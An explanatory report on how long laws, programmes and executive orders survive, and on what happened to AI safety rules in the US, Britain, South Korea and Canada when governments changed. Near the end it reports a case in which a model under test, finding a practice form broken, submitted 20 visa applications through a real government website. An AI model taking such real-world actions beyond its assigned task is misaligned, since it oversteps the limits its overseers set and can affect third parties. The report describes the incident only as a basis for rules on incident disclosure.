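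As with agencies, programmes were more likely to be cut or altered after a change of party, in this case in Congress. The risk grew with the ideological gap between the Congress that had created a programme and the current one. The number of programmes ended rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president and again after Republicans won Congress in the 1990s. On this basis, UChicago News predicted after Republicans took the House in the 2010 elections that programmes from President Obama's first two years were the most likely to be ended, while those from the Clinton years were almost impossible to end.

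### Major laws

The Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance, was the most prominent law from Obama's first two years. It survived more than fifty repeal votes in Congress from 2013 to 2016. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, examined when such efforts succeed. No government list of repeals exists, so they built one from old newspapers, reference books and histories. They found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 for each two-year Congress. These include the tax repeals of the 1920s, the end of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and the removal of several New Deal laws in the 1990s.

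Repeals came in bursts. Ragusa and Birkhead found that they were more likely when the majority party was ideologically united and when it had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforced each other. When Republicans won both chambers in 1995 after many years out of power, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity increased the predicted probability of repeal by 208 percent, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference, presumably because the party had already repealed most of what it wanted to.

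Some of their other results are what Tsebelis would expect. Repeal was more likely when the coalition that had passed a law lost its seats over time, and less likely when the House and Senate were further apart. Tax laws were among the most exposed, and Congress often repealed war measures soon after the war ended. But Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals do not simply rise when Congress passes many laws. They see repeals as long contests between two parties, in which the loser of one round waits for its chance.

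In *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2020) apply this to the Affordable Care Act. Republicans were back in power after years in the minority, but they were not united on health care. A promise to repeal a law is therefore a weak predictor of repeal, since a party's members may agree that they dislike the law and still disagree about what should replace it.

The study counts only major repeals as reversals, so it treats a law that Congress has stopped funding as surviving. LegBranch notes that laws can also lose their effect when the Supreme Court strikes them down, Congress withdraws their funding or they expire. The average of 1.3 repeals per Congress is not a hazard rate, because it does not account for how many major laws were available to repeal.

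### Executive orders

Executive orders should be the least durable of these instruments, because any president can cancel them alone. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) used survival analysis on US orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that an order's features and the political climate it later faced affected how long it lasted.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked these data and extended them to January 2021. They found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president because Thrower had recorded revocations by calendar year and presidents change partway through a year. Correcting the errors left the main results much the same, but adding or removing background variables, such as inflation or wartime, could make most of the political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The most robust finding was that disagreement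 between the president who issued an order and the one in office made revocation more likely.

Presidents have revoked about 25 percent of the nearly 6,500 executive orders in the extended data. In 1986 Reagan signed a single order that cancelled more than 360 earlier ones, about 23 percent of all the revocations in the original data. The White House said the cancelled orders were obsolete or inactive. The mass revocation earned press coverage for Reagan, who was campaigning against regulation, but it changed very little policy. A survival model that treats those revocations as separate political decisions will therefore overstate how often presidents reverse policy.

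It is easier to make the opposite error and assume that an order still has an effect because no president has revoked it. Many unrevoked orders no longer have any. An order that sold a piece of federal land in 1950 may still be in force on paper, but there is nothing left to apply. The 75 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about orders meant to bind future conduct.

Lowande and Poznansky separated executive orders whose results are hard to undo from the rest. The hard-to-undo orders release, move, alter or set aside government assets or staff, for example by selling a building, declassifying documents or reserving land for a wildlife refuge. They made up about 41 percent of the orders. Presidents revoked 21 percent of them, compared with 30 percent of the others.

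A closer test covered only the next full presidential term. On average, presidents revoked 11 percent of orders within that time. Orders whose results were hard to undo were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked, after adjusting for political conditions. A successor from the opposing party raised the chance of revocation by about 4.5 points across all orders. Most of that increase came from orders whose results were easy to undo, but the difference between the two groups in the effect of a change of party was not statistically significant. Lowande and Poznansky suggest that presidents gain something from publicly cancelling an opponent's order even when the cancellation achieves nothing.

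The two researchers had no direct information about what each order achieved. They classified 63 percent of the orders by computer, matching phrases in the titles, and the rest by hand. On a trial sample of 200 they agreed 88.5 percent of the time. The method also assumes that officials carried the orders out.

Their case studies show better how a result can outlast the order behind it. In 2015 President Obama recalled some military equipment that the federal government had given to local police, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Police departments returned it within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped most of it. In Michigan the National Guard blew up some old vehicles in target practice. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but that did not put more military equipment into circulation, because most of the recalled equipment no longer existed.

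After Reagan barred American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, the rule changed each time the presidency changed party. Clinton lifted the ban, George W. Bush restored it, Obama lifted it again, Trump restored and widened it, and Biden lifted it once more. Reversal was easy because each new president needed only to sign a document to change the rule for future payments.

Executive orders that presidents can easily reverse have become more common. Until the early 1950s, most orders directly decided what happened to government assets or staff. Since the Reagan years, only about one in five has done so. Modern orders more often set up a committee, ask agencies for recommendations or tell officials how to run their departments, and they work only while someone keeps applying them.

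### Measures that barely passed or barely failed

A policy can stay in force for 50 years and still have made little difference, if it would otherwise have been adopted a year later. To detect this, researchers have to track proposals that lost as well as those that won, but the two groups usually differ in popularity, cost and other ways.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied whether passing a policy makes it more likely to be law decades later, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He collected more than 800 American state ballot measures since 1900 that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.2 percent of the vote is much like one that wins 49.8 percent, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed their results. If the narrow winners are far more common in law decades later, the likely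 reason is that they passed. Economists call this comparison around a cut-off a regression discontinuity design.

In the paper's main estimate, passing a measure raised the chance that it, or some version of it, was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the measures that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. If the measures that passed had disappeared at a constant rate, their survival would imply a hazard rate of only about 0.2 percent a year.

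Many of the measures that narrowly lost passed later, mostly in the first few decades, but more than 60 percent were still not in force after 100 years. Groups that estimate the value of political campaigns often assume that a victory brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is more than ten times that.

His own estimate, that a victory adds at least 100 years on average, depends on extending the trend beyond the period he observed. The 100-year result is also less firm than the 20- and 40-year results, because only measures from the first quarter of the twentieth century are old enough to contribute to it.

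He checked several other explanations. Important measures lasted as well as trivial ones, whether he rated their impact himself or used official forecasts of their cost. Obsolete laws left on the books didn't explain the result either. When he removed policies that had arguably become obsolete, the gap grew, because legislatures often repeal such laws. The results were also similar across policy topics and political leanings.

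Close votes are unusual, and a measure with wide support would be more likely to pass eventually even if it lost the first time. Some states require more than a simple majority, so Freitas-Groff could look at measures that narrowly passed or failed with support well above half. The pattern was similar, though the sample was small. In a simulation, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support. His smaller datasets on bills in Congress and referendums outside the United States cover shorter periods and show a broadly similar pattern.

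### Fading attention

Voters' opinions change a great deal in 40 years. Freitas-Groff argues that the results of their votes persist anyway because people stop thinking about the issue. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Afterwards interest falls back towards normal, and politicians and campaigners move on. People who would like to repeal a measure that passed, or revive one that failed, have other priorities. The original decision therefore stays in place, even if most voters would now decide differently.

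A policy can be secure without being popular or even well known. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRiSS's account of the research, concludes that many policies are out of line with social welfare. A bad policy may stay locked in because nobody has got round to removing it, even if no powerful group defends it.

Two of his findings support the explanation. Measures that affected more people directly, or that had received more news coverage well before the campaign, were modestly less persistent, as he expected. People are likely to keep thinking about these subjects. He also found no evidence that voters changed their minds after seeing a policy in operation, or that policies built up their own support over time.

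That last finding seems to conflict with the account of federal programmes, in which interest groups and officials gather round a programme and protect it. Both may be right for the cases they cover. A federal programme often pays identifiable people, who notice when the money stops, whereas the beneficiaries of a state ballot measure on, for example, voting procedure or farming practices may hardly know that it exists.

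Persistence was also weaker where people could bargain over the terms. In Congress, failed bills often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. Negotiators can cut a proposed tax from 5 percent to 3 percent, but they have less room to compromise on a ban on a particular practice. Compromise lets the losing side recover part of what it wanted, so the result of the first vote matters less.

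### What the odds mean for AI rules

AI safety rules differ in both respects from the typical measure in these studies. Public interest in AI has grown since most of the rules came into force, so they have not had the quiet period that protects an ordinary state law. Many AI rules also depend on numbers that legislators can adjust. Opponents who cannot repeal such a rule can still ask for a higher threshold, as they might with SB 53, or a later date, like the one the EU set for its high-risk rules.

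AI rules should therefore be less durable than Freitas-Groff's 80 percent suggests. But if attention stays high, a defeated safety proposal also has a better chance of returning, probably in a milder form. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Rising attention makes law follow current opinion more closely, so its effect on AI safety depends on what voters and politicians come to want.

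AI rules may be more likely to survive when public attention to them fades. The requirement that US agencies keep AI inventories, a dull administrative duty, has survived. This is only one case, and there are other possible reasons for it, including that both parties found the inventories useful. But it suggests that forecasters should consider how visible each rule is before applying one survival rate to all of them.

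Newer commitments are also more vulnerable because of their age and legal form. If AI programmes resemble other federal programmes, they are at the greatest risk in their first ten years. At a 4 to 5 percent yearly chance of being changed or ended, a new programme has roughly a one in eleven chance of either happening within two years. Colorado's AI statute was replaced within its first two years, but one case does not show that the rate for AI is higher. Offices that ministers or presidents set up without a statute have even less protection, if Lewis's results for American agencies apply to them.

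The findings on irreversible results suggest that permissive policies can be harder to reverse than strict ones. Most safety rules require developers to keep reporting, officials to keep testing and inspectors to keep checking, and a successor can stop all of that at once. The 2023 order on AI, since revoked, consisted largely of such instructions. But if a government allows a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people will download copies, and no later order can retrieve them all. Publishing safety test results is also irreversible, so permissive policies do not always have the more lasting effects.

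Freitas-Groff suggests that because policies last so long, changes in technology may limit their usefulness sooner than politics does. This is a serious possibility for AI. In a survival study, SB 53 would count as fully in force in December 2026, although its computing threshold now misses some capable models. Over the next ten years, this kind of drift could weaken more AI rules than repeal does, and the hazard rates above do not measure it.

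### How far American evidence travels

Laws are unusually hard to repeal in the United States because it has several veto players where Britain normally has one. Lewis found that agencies faced about twice the hazard of termination when one party held both Congress and the presidency, which may indicate the effect of a change of government in a system like Britain's. On that reasoning, British laws should be less durable than American ones, with the difference showing mainly after elections that change the governing party.

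If fading attention is the main cause of persistence, however, the number of veto players matters less. A British minister has as many competing demands as an American senator, and an old rule that nobody mentions will probably survive in either country. Freitas-Groff's data on referendums outside the United States suggest the same, but they cover few referendums and do not go as far back as the American data. Nobody yet knows how much of the durability of American policies comes from inattention and how much from the difficulty of repeal.

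American presidents rely on executive orders partly because Congress is slow to act. A prime minister with a reliable majority has less need of them, so British or Canadian executive decisions may cover different subjects from American orders. A forecaster could therefore learn little about one country from another's average revocation rate.

The evidence is weakest for regimes where elections do not change who governs. Lewis measured danger by whether the presidency had passed to the other party, and Ragusa and Birkhead by how long the new majority had been out of power. Both measures would stay at zero throughout a personalist ruler's 30 years in office. Averages drawn from thousands of American decisions are also a poor guide to such a regime, because much depends on what catches one person's attention. In a democracy, thousands of politicians, campaigners and journalists compete to bring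 neglected subjects back to notice, and their interests partly cancel out.

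## What happened to AI safety rules when governments changed

Survival rates from decades of American laws are only a rough guide to how long AI commitments last, but a few AI commitments have now been through a change of government. The clearest cases are in the United States, Britain, South Korea and Canada. New leaders usually kept some parts of a predecessor's AI policy and dropped others, so each case is easier to judge part by part.

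### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. At 110 pages, it was the longest executive order ever, according to Brookings (2024). Most of it gave federal agencies tasks, such as writing reports or guidance, with deadlines of up to 270 days. By the order's first anniversary, the White House reported that agencies had completed all 150 of its requirements. Brookings thought this work might outlive a repeal because it was being done inside the agencies. Brookings scholar Nicol Turner Lee was less confident and wanted Congress to write the order's main parts into law.

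Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once. The revocation ended the order's instructions but left in place what agencies had already produced under them. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

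Finished reports lasted best when governments changed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted an industry policy director who expected completed work to stay in place unless agencies replaced it. One example is a Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity risks in finance. It needed no further action, so a new government had nothing to stop. But it also imposed no requirements, so it protects people only if banks and regulators still use it.

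Some of the rules on the government's own use of AI survived. A March 2024 memorandum required agencies to test, in real conditions, systems that affected people's safety or rights, and to check whether they treated some groups worse than others. Its April 2025 replacement dropped the notice and the opt-out, as described earlier, but kept the public inventories of AI systems. Those inventories began with an order Trump signed in December 2020, which may help explain why he kept them. Agencies did not always take them seriously, even under Biden. Brookings notes that the Justice Department listed only four uses of AI in its 2023 inventory. None was facial recognition, although congressional auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

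### The reporting rule that never took effect

The most significant rule lost to the revocation was still in draft. Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the department sent companies a single mandatory survey. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

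The proposal would have required any company with a model or computing cluster above a certain size to report to the department every quarter on what it had done and what it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from the department. It would have had to describe how it protected its model weights and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The relevant tests covered biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves. A company that fell below the threshold would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. The proposal gave the department no power to stop a release.

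Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the department did not finish the rule in the 101 days before the inauguration. IAPP reported that the rulemaking and the sharing of test results both halted on 20 January 2025.

Finishing the rule in the last weeks of Biden's term might not have saved it. An agency normally needs months to remove a final rule because it has to go through a new round of proposal and comment. But under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature can cancel a recently completed rule. In early 2025 that power covered rules completed since about August 2024, and Republicans held both chambers. The department had proposed its rule after that cutoff, so any final version would have been open to cancellation.

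Some of the effort lasted. The 2024 survey had already given officials one round of answers, although information about AI models goes out of date quickly. California's SB 53 later used the same figure, 10^26 training operations, that Order 14110 had set as its general reporting threshold. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later president could try again without a new law if Congress keeps the act in force.

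### Standards and testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress asked for it in a law passed at the end of Trump's first term, and NIST released it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's Order 14110. Revoking the order therefore did not affect the framework. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity policies.

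The AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, had less protection. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 without a statute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Its first director left in February 2025. The following month *Wired* reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreements with the institute's outside research partners.

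In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and became industry's main contact in government for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in CIO Dive), although the standards were voluntary and the institute had no power to limit anyone. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would also look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

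Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the same core mission, backed by both parties, under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition.

Later events favour MacKenzie on testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the result as much like the system under Biden. More companies were cooperating than before the change of president. But Carvao was right that the institute's purpose had narrowed, and no federal testing body still worked on some of the dropped subjects, such as fairness. CAISI is therefore a poor example of hollowing out, because it kept, or even extended, the part of its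 purpose that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### The White House pledges

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised to have their models tested before release, including by outsiders, to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to help people recognise AI-generated content. According to the published text, the companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

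Congress has passed no such regulations, and Trump's revocation did not mention the pledges, so they still apply under their own terms. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* reported that Anthropic had removed a reference to the pledges from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly on security, so the scores probably understate compliance. They also cannot show whether conduct worsened after Biden left office, because there are no earlier scores for comparison. The main effect of the change of president was that the White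 House no longer had a stake in whether the companies kept their word.

### Party and money

Party difference is the simplest explanation for the revocation. In December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. This fits the finding that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of opponents.

Two of the measures that survived began in Trump's first term, when he ordered the inventories and Congress asked for the risk framework. Cameron Kerry of Brookings told IAPP that the broad outline of Biden's order resembled Trump's earlier orders on AI, and that he did not expect the new administration to want hostile states to have advanced models. On this view, Trump shared some of the order's aims but rejected it because he saw it as a Biden achievement and a burden on companies.

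The Lever, an investigative news site, put more weight on money in a September 2026 report by Freddy Brewster. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises his timeline of donations to MAGA Inc., a campaign fund supporting Trump:

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman | $5 million |
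| March 2025 | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | $5 million |
| September 2025 | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | $25 million |

Less than three months after the Brockmans' gift, the Commerce Department formally withdrew the reporting rule. Brewster also describes a campaign against the rule by companies that now say they have always welcomed federal regulation. A company can favour regulation in general and still oppose a particular rule.

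Trump had promised to revoke the underlying order long before the Brockmans gave the $25 million, and IAPP had described the rulemaking as halted eight months before they gave it, so the dates do not suggest that the money stopped the rule. The rule stayed on the official agenda until December 2025, which is why The Lever treats it as still under consideration, but no order still required the department to finish it.

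Campaign donations may still have mattered earlier. According to *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, a French summary of The Lever's report, OpenAI and investors who opposed the rule began giving to Trump's campaign before the election. They may have influenced Trump's position or backed a candidate who already agreed with them, and the timing of the donations doesn't show which. In June 2026, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 approved partners, so the donations did not give the company lasting freedom from government control (The Next Web, 2026).

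### Britain: the institute stayed and the bill never came

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It chose not to propose an AI law and relied on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation from companies. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It had the votes to close the institute or pass the rules, but it kept the institute and did not introduce a bill.

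In November 2024 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make AI companies' testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had put the bill off to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. If so, an American election helped to delay a British law, and British veto players alone don't explain the delay.

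Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute the same month. It would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick made a similar change in Washington four months later, but in Britain a centre-left government was changing a body that it had inherited from the right and wanted to keep. The institute carried on testing new models for dangerous capabilities. Because the bill never came, the institute still has no statute to protect it from a future minister.

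When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, Labour stayed in power and the government's position on the bill did not change. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles on AI before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Three prime ministers from two parties have now governed without an AI safety statute. The first opposed one, and his Labour successors put other things ahead of it.

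### South Korea: a law that outlasted its president

South Korea's AI Basic Act went through the most dramatic change of government of the four. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later the assembly passed the act with 260 of the 264 votes. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidency on 3 June.

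The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks, and the government's detailed rules set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies must also label AI-generated content and keep people in charge of systems that greatly affect lives or rights, such as those used in health care or lending.

Lee's party already held a majority in the assembly when the act passed, and it supplied most of the votes, with nearly all its members in favor. The party kept that majority when Lee became president, so repealing the law would have meant reversing its own decision of a few months before. The case is therefore a weak test of how well a statute holds up under a successor who opposes it.

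Some legislators still tried to soften the act by proposing to suspend companies' duties for three years. The assembly did not agree, but the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will impose no fines before January 2027. Even then, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Whether the commitment lasts in practice depends on what the ministry does when the grace period ends.

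### Canada: a bill that ran out of time

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The governing Liberals lacked a majority, and a parliamentary committee was still working on the bill two and a half years later. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and suspended Parliament until 24 March while his party chose a new leader. The suspension ended the parliamentary session, which caused the bill to lapse.

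The House of Commons can vote to restore such bills when it returns, but Mark Carney, who became prime minister on 14 March, called an election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to sit. Bills do not carry over from a dissolved Parliament to the next one, so the bill would have had to start again.

Carney's Liberals won the election and could have reintroduced the bill. Instead, his new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the bill would not return in the same form. The same party was still in power with different priorities, so running out of time was only part of the reason the bill ended. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, continued under Carney.

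### The four countries compared

| Instrument | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14110 | Trump succeeds Biden, January 2025 | Repealed the same day |
| US: finished agency reports | Same | Kept, but they bind nobody |
| US: memorandum on government AI | Same | Replaced; inventories kept, notice and opt-out dropped |
| US: proposed reporting rule | Same | Halted, then withdrawn before taking effect |
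| US: NIST risk framework | Same | Kept; White House asked for narrower content |
| US: AI Safety Institute | Same | Kept under a new name with a narrower purpose |
| US: company pledges | Same | Not withdrawn; compliance uneven |
| UK: AI Safety Institute | Labour succeeds the Conservatives, July 2024 | Kept, then renamed with a narrower purpose |
| UK: promised AI bill | Burnham succeeds Starmer, 2026 | Still not introduced |
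| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Lee succeeds Yoon, June 2025 | Kept; fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
| Canada: AI and Data Act | Carney succeeds Trudeau, March 2025 | Lapsed before becoming law |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Same | Kept |

Commitments that were still proposals did worst. The American reporting rule, the British bill and the Canadian act all failed before they bound anyone, so no legislature had to repeal them. A new leader can end a proposal just by working on other things. The institutes did better than their weak legal protection would suggest, perhaps because they cost little, companies find them useful and ministers can redirect them without closing them.

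These cases show that a change of party does not always end a commitment, since Labour kept the Conservatives' institute, and that a commitment can fail without one, as in Canada. They are too few to establish a general rule. The table has twelve rows but only a handful of changes of leader, and seven of the rows depend on one president taking office. Dividing Order 14110 into more or fewer parts would change the tally without changing the evidence.

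The period observed is also short. South Korea's act has lasted about two years since the assembly passed it. A law with a 1 percent chance of ending each year would have a 98 percent chance of lasting that long, and a law with a 10 percent chance of ending each year would still have an 81 percent chance. The act's survival so far is therefore only weak evidence that it is durable. All four countries are also rich democracies with close ties to the United States, and their choices influenced one another.

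### The midterms of November 2026

American voters elected a Democratic House and Senate on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Trump remains president until January 2029. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, projected that Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Hashim doubted that AI had decided many votes outside local contests, but thought strong AI legislation was now much more likely.

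Leading Democrats have AI bills ready, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and wants to clarify when companies are liable for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers. Either proposal would go further than Order 14110, which did not require outside evaluation of private companies' models or create a regulator.

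Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and a veto would be hard to override. An override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's highest projection, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. Under the Senate's usual 60-vote rule, they would need four Republican senators just to send Trump an ordinary bill.

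Supporters of AI rules could attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, so that a president who vetoed the rules would lose the rest of the bill too. The law that led to NIST's AI risk framework passed this way, as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto. But many Republicans voted to override because they wanted the defence bill, and they might refuse to support it if it carried AI rules they opposed.

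Congress cannot revive Order 14110 or make Trump issue a new one. It needs his signature, or a two-thirds majority, to write CAISI into law or to restrict his existing powers, such as the export controls he used against Anthropic in June 2026. He can still change the voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which he created by executive order that month.

Democrats can do several things without the president's agreement. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. Either chamber can also hold up spending, and committees can demand documents and sworn testimony. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. In the minority they could only ask, but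 from January they will be able to issue subpoenas.

The new majorities can also block a law that would override state AI rules, so California's SB 53 is safer from Congress for at least two years. Democrats might still accept limits on state laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mix of state rules to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

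Forecasters differ on whether Trump would sign a bill on the most advanced AI models. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports Hashim's prediction that such a bill will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. The article also reports a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that years of anger at social media companies after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Trump seems more likely to sign than he did in 2025, because his administration has since restricted the release of advanced models, but he has so far preferred to decide case by case.

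A law that Trump signed would start with supporters in both parties, which Executive Order 14110 never had. Lewis's evidence about agencies suggests that this support should help the law last. If Trump instead vetoes every bill, the new Congress's most lasting product may be the documents and testimony that its committees publish, because a later majority cannot erase what the public has already learned.

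## Reversals by governments that stayed in office

Governments also change AI policy while they remain in office. In 2026 the Trump administration reversed itself on AI several times with no change in party control of Congress. The European Union delayed part of its AI Act under Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president whose staff had drafted it.

### Washington's turn towards control

For about a year after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, his administration largely left AI companies alone. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times analysis reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces that approach to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who ran AI policy until he left the government in 2026.

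In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting such models before release "just like an FDA drug".

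In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order hours before the ceremony. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and Sacks and others persuaded him that this would help Chinese competitors. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a similar order with a 30-day review (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026).

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. The NSA handles electronic spying and defends military networks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the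 framework authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

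The letter did not strictly break the June order. Section 3(c) provides only that the order itself creates no licensing power, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control statute and the regulations under it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this use of the statute and regulations unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had advised in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

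The Trump administration had also abandoned a more suitable tool in May 2025. Biden's rule on exports of chips and model weights, issued earlier that year, would have created a control category for weights, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Without it, officials had only the power to write to companies one at a time.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short. The government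 had therefore replaced a public restriction with private promises, which another secretary could drop or tighten without telling anyone else.

### The October reporting demand

In September the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord on safety that Trump called "morally binding". In early October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on it.

The task force's first case came within days. Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the live one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. On 9 October the task force responded that companies must disclose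 such incidents and repair any harm.

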